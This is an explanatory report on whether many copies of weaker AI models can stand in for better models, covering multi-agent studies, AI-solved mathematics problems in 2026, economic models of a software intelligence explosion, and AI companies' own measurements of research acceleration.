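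Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of thinking tokens fixed instead. They compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 500 thinking tokens per question, the single agent answered 39 percent correctly on average and a debating team 38 percent. With only 100 tokens, the debating team did better, by 37 to 29 percent, but that is too few tokens for much useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should usually have the advantage, because its messages to other agents can't contain more information about the answer than it already has. Teams can still do better if one agent has so much text to read that it overlooks or confuses important parts.

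Larger teams have further drawbacks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance typically rises and then falls as the number of agents increases, while token use grows with the square of that number. On logic and algebra questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27 percent when the number of agents increased from one to eight.

Giving one agent more time isn't always better. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made agents keep working until they had used up a set budget, and their accuracy eventually leveled off or fell. With longer budgets, they sometimes lost correct answers they had reached with shorter ones. In the mathematical model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), whether a budget is better used on one stronger agent or many weaker ones depends partly on how quickly a single agent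 is still improving at that budget.

The most encouraging result for large teams comes from work that divides well and is easy to check. In *WybeCoder* (2026), AI agents write programs and proofs that the programs are correct, and a computer checks the proofs. One team splits each proof into smaller goals and shares the results. Up to about 1,200 model calls, giving one such team more computation worked better than starting separate teams. For an agent that worked through the problem in sequence, starting again worked better after about 22 calls.

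Overall, the evidence suggests that many copies of a weaker model substitute best for a better model when answers are easy to check and the work divides cleanly. If answers are easy to check but the work doesn't divide cleanly, separate attempts still help, but each additional one helps less. If the work divides cleanly but answers are hard to check, a team can do well as long as something catches its errors. A better model matters most for long sequential work with no reliable check. However, few studies directly compare many copies of a weak model with one copy of a strong model at equal cost, and most of the team experiments used models that companies have since replaced.

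### Kasparov against the World

Kasparov's 1999 chess game against an online crowd is perhaps the best-known human comparison. More than 50,000 people took part, and the game lasted 62 moves over four months. Kasparov won, but said it took more effort than any other game he had played.

For most of the game, the crowd followed one of its four expert advisers, Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who had already won the US women's championship. Krush and other strong players analyzed positions in depth and discussed them with members of the public on an internet forum. The game is therefore not good evidence that tens of thousands of amateurs were almost as good as one world champion.

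The crowd's contribution is therefore very hard to separate from the experts'. The public could suggest and examine many lines of play, which is easy to divide among many people, while the advisers helped judge which lines were good. A vote without advisers would probably have produced much weaker chess. The game is better evidence for combining a large group with a few skilled judges than for relying on a large group alone.

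### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to trade copies for quality, because it needs no slow laboratory experiments and computers can check proofs written in the formal language Lean. In 2026, AI went from solving mostly minor open problems to solving some of the most famous ones. More attempts and better models both contributed, but the results are much easier to explain by better models than by more attempts.

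In spring 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI as very good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" posed by Paul Erdős. He said that AI had helped with about fifty of them and that about six hundred remained. Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao comparing the systems to machines that can jump two meters high in a mountain range. The machines had reached the tops of the low walls, and might reach a few more after the next big advance in the models.

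AI models soon solved harder problems. In April, the mathematician Thomas Bloom included the unit distance problem in a list of top Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, an OpenAI model settled it the next month by finding a counterexample. In August, OpenAI published solutions, costing less than $2,000 each, to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

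The October release provides part of the answer. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The proofs covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, so the model wasn't solving only the easiest ones. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples.

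The amount of computation per result was modest. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result.

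So the number of results depended heavily on quantity, because a company that tried only ten problems would have expected about one success. But OpenAI used that quantity to cover many problems and didn't need thousands of attempts at each one, so each proof is mainly evidence of a better model.

Results on a fixed set of problems support the same conclusion. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consists of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. The Sociable reports that public models wrote confident proofs for all ten, two of which passed expert review. OpenAI used a stronger internal model, with help from mathematicians, and judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. OpenAI later updated its report. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the company believed an unreleased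 model could beat such challenges with a simple prompting strategy. That belief is weaker evidence than a count of correct proofs would be.

For the hardest problems, OpenAI used many copies as well as a better model. In September, it published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. That is thousands of times the cost of an average October result. The October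 proof that ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie also came from outside the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more than three hours.

It is unclear whether solving the Navier–Stokes problem required 10,000 agents, and work from outside OpenAI may also have contributed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused the company of benefiting from leaked details of their work. If they are right, the model and the number of copies do not fully explain the result.

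### Separating better models from more attempts

The most useful number would be the success rate per attempt on each problem. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats a secondhand claim that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in about 48 percent of attempts. If that is correct, one or two attempts would usually be enough. An older model with a success rate of 0.1 percent would need about 650 attempts to match the newer model's chance of success in one. If the older model's success rate were zero, more attempts would not help.

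An overall success rate can't distinguish these cases. The October model made progress on about 9 percent of its problems. If it had a 9 percent chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would have produced results on about 62 percent. If it was almost certain to succeed on 9 percent of them and unable to solve the rest, nine more attempts would have added almost nothing. The truth is probably between these two extremes.

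OpenAI could test whether repeated runs would solve more problems by running the same model once more on the roughly 3,600 where it failed. If every problem had the same 9 percent chance of being solved on each run, the second run would produce more than 300 new results, but if the model had already solved nearly all the problems it could, the run would produce hardly any.

To measure the value of the better model, OpenAI could give an older model the same problems, prompts and total budget, which would allow more attempts if the older model is cheaper to run. Both sets of proofs would need the same checks. Only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI quickly withdrew three papers, so checking could easily take longer than the attempts. An equivalent test for Navier–Stokes would run 1, 100 and 10,000 copies of the same model from the same starting information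 and compare how often each group finds a proof.

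## Which quantity drives research acceleration

Unlike a proof of an old conjecture, a discovery about how to train or run AI models makes the next model better. If AI makes enough of these discoveries, each generation of AI can help produce the next one faster. Economists and forecasters have built several mathematical models of this process, but they disagree about whether the acceleration would come mainly from having more AIs doing research or from having better ones.

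### One number for software progress

Most of these models start from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software level)^β

The *software level* is how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of equal quality, for example. The exponent λ is the parallel discount, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and in AI they have already found some of the easiest ones, such as removing duplicate text from training data. If β is 0.25, each doubling of the software level cuts its growth rate by 16 percent unless research effort increases.

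Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this framework to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the point where AI does all the research. Doubling the software level then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so research effort rises in proportion to the software level. The equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(λ − β)

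If λ is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating without new chips, a process called a software intelligence explosion. The ratio *r* = λ ÷ β is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of software takes six months. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 16 percent less time than the one before, so the fifth takes three months. Even infinitely many doublings would take just over three years in total, so the process would have to hit some limit before then. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the fifth doubling takes two years.

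Tadepalli lists the published estimates of *r*. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4, and the other estimates have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges include 1, so the historical data don't settle whether research would accelerate or slow down.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates the same loop. It holds computing power for experiments constant and makes cognitive labor proportional to the software level. It counts smarter AI as more parallel workers, so quality and quantity become one number, as in efficiency units. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the team behind *AI 2027*, criticizes counting smarter AI this way.

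### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, thinks that treating research effort as a single number leaves out something essential. It would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. *Capability* (α) is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research labor each chip provides on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the number of chips gives total AI labor, *X*, measured in human researchers. The *L* human researchers can do any task.

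The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is between 0 and 1, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. When the human researchers spend all their time on the tasks that AI can't do, the research capacity of the whole company is

capacity = [α^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Because σ is below 1, the exponent on *X* is negative, and the first term shrinks toward zero as AI labor grows. With unlimited AI labor, only the human term remains:

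maximum capacity = *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. With half the tasks automated, unlimited copies raise research capacity to at most 5.9 times what the human researchers could do alone. With 90 percent automated, the maximum is about 370 times.

Some of this gain comes from people having more time. If AI takes over half the tasks, researchers can spend twice as long on each remaining task, which doubles capacity. The other factor of three comes from substitution, because a huge amount of work on the automated tasks partly makes up for limited work on the rest. If substitution were impossible (σ = 0), the maximums would be 2 and 10 instead of 5.9 and 370. At σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they would be 59 and about 760,000. We can therefore be much more confident that a maximum exists than about how large it is.

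The table shows research capacity with limited amounts of AI labor, calculated from the same formulas. A value of 1 is what the human researchers could do alone.

| Tasks automated | AI labor 10 times human labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

Increasing AI labor from 10 to 1,000 times human labor hardly matters when AI can do only half the tasks. Raising the share of automated tasks from 90 to 99 percent doesn't help either when there is only 10 times as much AI labor as human labor. At 99 percent, AI labor is spread so thinly across tasks that people do best by returning to some of the automated ones, and capacity equals human labor plus AI labor.

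To find out whether progress can keep accelerating, Tadepalli assumes that each 1 percent rise in the software level increases efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. With chips and human staff fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both of the following to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

The efficiency condition is essentially Eth and Davidson's. If it holds but the capability condition fails, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, while progress depends more and more on the people doing the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do almost everything, but its labor grows too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers.

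These terms don't quite match total cognitive labor and best-system quality. For Tadepalli, an AI that gets better at a task it can already do has become more efficient, not more capable. Efficiency therefore includes a lot of what people normally mean by quality.

### How close the two conditions are

Tadepalli estimates each return by comparing the growth of an output with the growth of research staff. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines Gundlach and colleagues' 3.22-fold yearly gain with three slower estimates based on training, which gives about 2.5-fold. Each doubling of research input has therefore come with a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency, which corresponds to efficiency returns of 1.07. Using the 3.22-fold figure alone would raise the returns to about 1.36.

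Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons as a substitute, assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. The 96 tasks in METR's current set provide an estimate of how much work lies in tasks of each length. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 percent of the remaining work. If people still do half the work, one doubling cuts their share to 20 percent and a second cuts it to 8 percent.

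The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
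| Neither met | 7% |

Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for very noisy data. The 95 percent intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

The capability estimate seems the less reliable of the two. METR chose tasks that it could define clearly and time people doing, but an AI company's work may include many more long, vague projects, so the 60 percent figure could be much too high. Tadepalli partly accounts for this by trying a wide range of values, which gives median capability returns of 2.0 across the draws instead of 3.45.

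The efficiency estimate may also be too high because it counts only staff as research input. AI companies' computing power has also grown quickly, about fourfold a year at OpenAI, and some past efficiency gains probably came from running more experiments. If experiment compute grew at that rate and counted equally with staff, efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8, below the threshold. Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

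The model also doesn't treat superhuman research taste as a separate factor. An AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task. The complaint about first-year students therefore still applies within each task, where enough poor work can replace excellent work. Tadepalli accepts this but finds such substitution more plausible within one task than across all of AI research. The model never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what happens once human researchers are unnecessary.

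### More coding or better research taste

The team behind *AI 2027* expects research taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. In its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, AI improves at both coding labor, which is the work of setting up and running experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

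A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* who discussed the model with its developers summarizes the equations. With *C* for experiment compute, *H* for coding labor and *w* for the weight on compute, the main ones are

experiment throughput = [*w* × (*C*^0.65)^(−0.155) + (1 − *w*) × (*H*^0.5)^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155)

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software = research effort ÷ (software level)^β

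The exponent of 0.5 on coding labor reflects diminishing returns to adding labor in parallel. The exponent of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so coding labor and experiment compute limit each other, but not severely. Coding labor combines many tasks that AI automates gradually, as in Tadepalli's model, and the elasticity of substitution between these tasks is lower, at one third.

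Taste multiplies everything else, which makes it much more powerful than coding labor. If compute and coding labor have equal weight, multiplying coding labor by 100 raises experiment throughput 2.9-fold, and multiplying it by a million raises throughput 13-fold. The developers assume that a researcher in the top 0.1 percent has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Raising taste from the median to that level would therefore increase research effort more than multiplying coding labor by 100 would, and it wouldn't require more chips.

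The equal weights are only an illustration. The developers are very unsure how much coding labor can speed up research. Their 90 percent interval for research speed with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

The first major milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, further gains in coding matter less and less because the company is short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends on how long AI takes to match the best human researcher's research taste, at which point it can do all the research. AI reaches that point sooner if it already has good research taste when it automates coding.

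Once AI does all the research, the question is whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when *effective compute* (training compute × software level) doubles once. If chips and coding labor add nothing more, research effort rises with the software level to the power *m*, so

growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(*m* − β)

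This equation has the same form as Eth and Davidson's, but with improving taste in place of a growing number of workers. If *m* is larger than β, growth accelerates through taste alone, which the developers call a taste-only singularity.

In the median case, *m* is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so with taste alone, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. AI can improve quickly even without such a taste-only singularity, because the model also includes growing computing power. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes about five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, and 26 percent take less than a year.

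The developers have since revised the model twice. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that time horizons had grown faster than they expected. The update changed the predicted timing of the acceleration in AI research much more than its predicted mechanism.

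*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a delay to its takeoff model between finding a better training method and benefiting from it, because a company usually has to train a new model first. The earlier version let better software take effect immediately. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Based on a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research, Lifland also raised the estimated rate at which AI taste improves by about 10 percent, and the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. These revisions make very fast takeoffs more likely. If nothing else changed, they would raise *m* to about 0.29, still slightly below β.

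In preliminary results from that test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. This is important if it holds up, but the test uses tasks with verifiable answers. Much of taste is deciding what to work on when nobody will know for months whether the choice was right, and the model could perform very differently at that.

The numbers for taste remain the weakest part of the model. The developers write that only some of the parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They assume that each step up the human range multiplies taste by the same factor, and extend this pattern far beyond the best human. The commenter points out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would then have about 50 times the median taste, and doubts that anyone knows whether research ideas can be that much better. One developer cites a survey that supports the pattern within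 the human range, but it had only 12 respondents.

### When experiments are scarce

The case for research taste depends on experiments being scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a month, and three of them lead to improvements. With ten times as many AI researchers, it would have ten times as many proposals but could still test only 100. If a better model chose experiments and six led to improvements, progress would double.

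Extra copies could still help by checking the code before an expensive run, designing smaller experiments or arguing about which proposals are best. But the copies also need chips, and a company that uses more of its chips to run AI researchers has fewer left for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how severe the bottleneck is. Their σ is the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, whereas Tadepalli's is between research tasks. Whitfill and Wu consider what happens when AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips stays the same.

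If σ is above 1, labor can replace experiments well enough that the bottleneck doesn't stop the process. An explosion then requires λ to exceed β, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

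They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computation and employees from 2014 to 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies respond by using much more computation per employee, computation and labor are probably good substitutes. The simplest version of this analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that a software intelligence explosion is at least possible.

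Their other version accounts for the growing size of experiments. A test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to how a method will work on a huge one, so the relevant quantity may be the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. Each unit of computation became cheaper, but these experiments became more expensive because the best models grew so quickly. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more of these large experiments.

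Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Comparing the two estimates is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

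Even a σ near zero would not rule out the kind of explosion in the AI Futures Model. Whitfill and Wu count labor in efficiency units, but if taste instead multiplies what a company learns from each experiment, better researchers can keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of experiments. The limit depends on how much better the best possible choice of experiments is than the current one.

### Slow corporations

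Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* examines the bottleneck by comparing three imaginary AI companies with the same total computation but very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Mixed, with some of the world's best | Level of the world's 100 best |
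| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future frontier company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after 200,000 AI researchers, who think 50 times as fast as people, take over its research.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. They argue that if losing that much labor slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by a similar factor. They expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects only a small speedup has to explain why extra labor would become nearly useless just beyond the amount today's companies happen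 to have.

These guesses allow for a large bottleneck. AutomatedCorp has 10 million researcher-years of labor and NormalCorp has 4,000, so a 2,500-fold increase in labor, along with a large improvement in quality, produces only a 20-fold speedup. Much of that speedup comes from researchers working faster. The post applies a parallel discount of 0.3 to the larger workforce, so 50 times as many researchers are worth only about 3.2 times as much labor (50^0.3), but it applies no such discount to making them 50 times as fast.

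In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, several readers questioned the symmetry. One noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and that nobody knows how to run such a company. AI companies have adapted their methods to the current balance of labor and chips, so a sudden change in either direction could hurt them. The commenter thought a fairer comparison would be a SlowCorp that had always worked with that ratio and had automated far more of its experiments, but couldn't guess how well it would do. This objection weakens the tenfold estimate, though AutomatedCorp's researchers would have 50 years to adapt.

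Greenblatt and Lifland argue that research can work well at very different ratios of labor to compute, noting that the compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. A commenter objected that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown as much, because frontier models had grown too. If those experiments are the bottleneck, the history doesn't show that companies can do well with very different ratios of labor to experiments.

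Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. If it developed its methods for a training run a thousandth of the size, it could do many more experiments close to that size. It would lose the benefit of the extra training compute, which Greenblatt estimated as equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but much faster research might soon make up for that.

The commenter agreed that this was plausible but doubted it would work for every kind of discovery. Researchers probably couldn't have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, because it wasn't capable enough for the methods to show any effect. Another commenter noted that many published ideas work on small models and fail on large ones. Greenblatt replied that if small-scale results never carried over, all past progress in algorithms would be irrelevant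 to more powerful AI, yet companies still use the transformer, the design behind language models since 2017. Probably only some discoveries carry over, and the size of the speedup depends on what share of them do.

Another reply was that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt agreed that parallel work could be inefficient, but noted that the researchers in AutomatedCorp are also faster and better. With a discount exponent of 0.4, about the harshest Greenblatt had heard of, 50 times as many workers would still be worth about five times as much labor.

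### What to track under each model

The models give different predictions for a year in which running AI gets much cheaper and nothing else changes. The table shows how much a 20-fold increase in AI labor would speed up software progress, starting from a point where AI provides 100 times as much labor as people. All the models use a parallel discount of 0.5, and those that include both labor and experiments weight them equally.

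| Model | Speedup from 20 times as much AI labor | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 4.5x | Doublings of software for each doubling of research effort |
| Tadepalli, 50% of tasks automated | 1.03x | Share of research tasks that AI can do |
| Tadepalli, 90% automated | 1.9x | Computation needed to do a fixed task |
| AI Futures Model, coding fully automated | 1.8x | Research taste |
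| Whitfill and Wu, σ = 2.58 | 4.3x | Total AI labor and how fast ideas get harder to find |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ = 0 | None | Number of near-frontier experiments |

Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli concludes that governments trying to slow AI progress could focus on efficiency, since an explosion is impossible in the model if efficiency returns stay at or below 1.

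Until coding is fully automated, the developers of the AI Futures Model now prefer to track *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that uplift is about 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Reaching 20 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Coding uplift would be a less reliable measure if research taste is what matters. It could keep rising quickly after an Automated Coder arrives while research hardly accelerates. Measuring how often the experiments AI chooses turn out to be worth running would then be more informative.

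## What AI companies' own measurements show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing detailed figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. The figures cover how much work AI agents do, how good the agents' research decisions are, and how fast each company's models are improving. Most of the underlying data are private, though METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

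### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct figure for the amount of AI labor. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so a researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours has used three agent-workdays, even if all three agents fail. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours of human work, including the time of helper agents started by other agents.

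Estimates of how much human work an agent's running time represents vary widely. Suppose an agent writes 45 tokens per second, the slower speed in Dean's example, for eight hours without pausing. It writes about 1.3 million tokens, which is more than five human workdays if converted at the speed of human thought, but 0.16 to 1.6 workdays if converted using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays could therefore equal between half a human workday and 17. Running time also includes time agents spend waiting for programs to finish, which adds no thinking.

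The labor is also unevenly spread among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so much of the total may come from a minority of heavy users.

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of research work. Token use grew for every type between January and August, especially for technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. A plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out, so this share understates how much planning matters. Still, people set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

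People also had to help with execution at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include many of the harder ones.

There are signs that the extra labor was useful. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' support sessions, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers'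 time.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's best-known measure of AI labor is how much code its engineers merge. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

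In a July 2026 note, Kwa, a METR researcher, estimates how much more research this code could represent. The simplest version divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

*Researcher uplift* is how many times faster all researchers would have to work to get the same benefit without AI. If they used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

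That formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, but the answer hardly depends on it. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers will spend the time AI saves on other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour produces the same increase.

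| Elasticity between coding and other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9 |

Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time coding. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

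The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code rose only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that much of the new code also has little value and that the real increase could be closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 under the simple formula. Kwa has also seen colleagues at METR produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

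### How good Claude's research decisions are

*When AI builds itself* also includes a test of judgment. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that held up the session. It then showed several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

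Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At these rates, Claude would have the better suggestion in most cases only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The comparison may also favor Claude because nobody carried out its suggestions. The judge knew what was wrong with the researcher's step but couldn't see problems that would have emerged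 only from trying Claude's.

Claude has done well when it could test its own choices. In an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' success is partly due to the quantity of labor, since two people work only about 80 hours in a week. The method they found worked less well on Anthropic's full-scale models.

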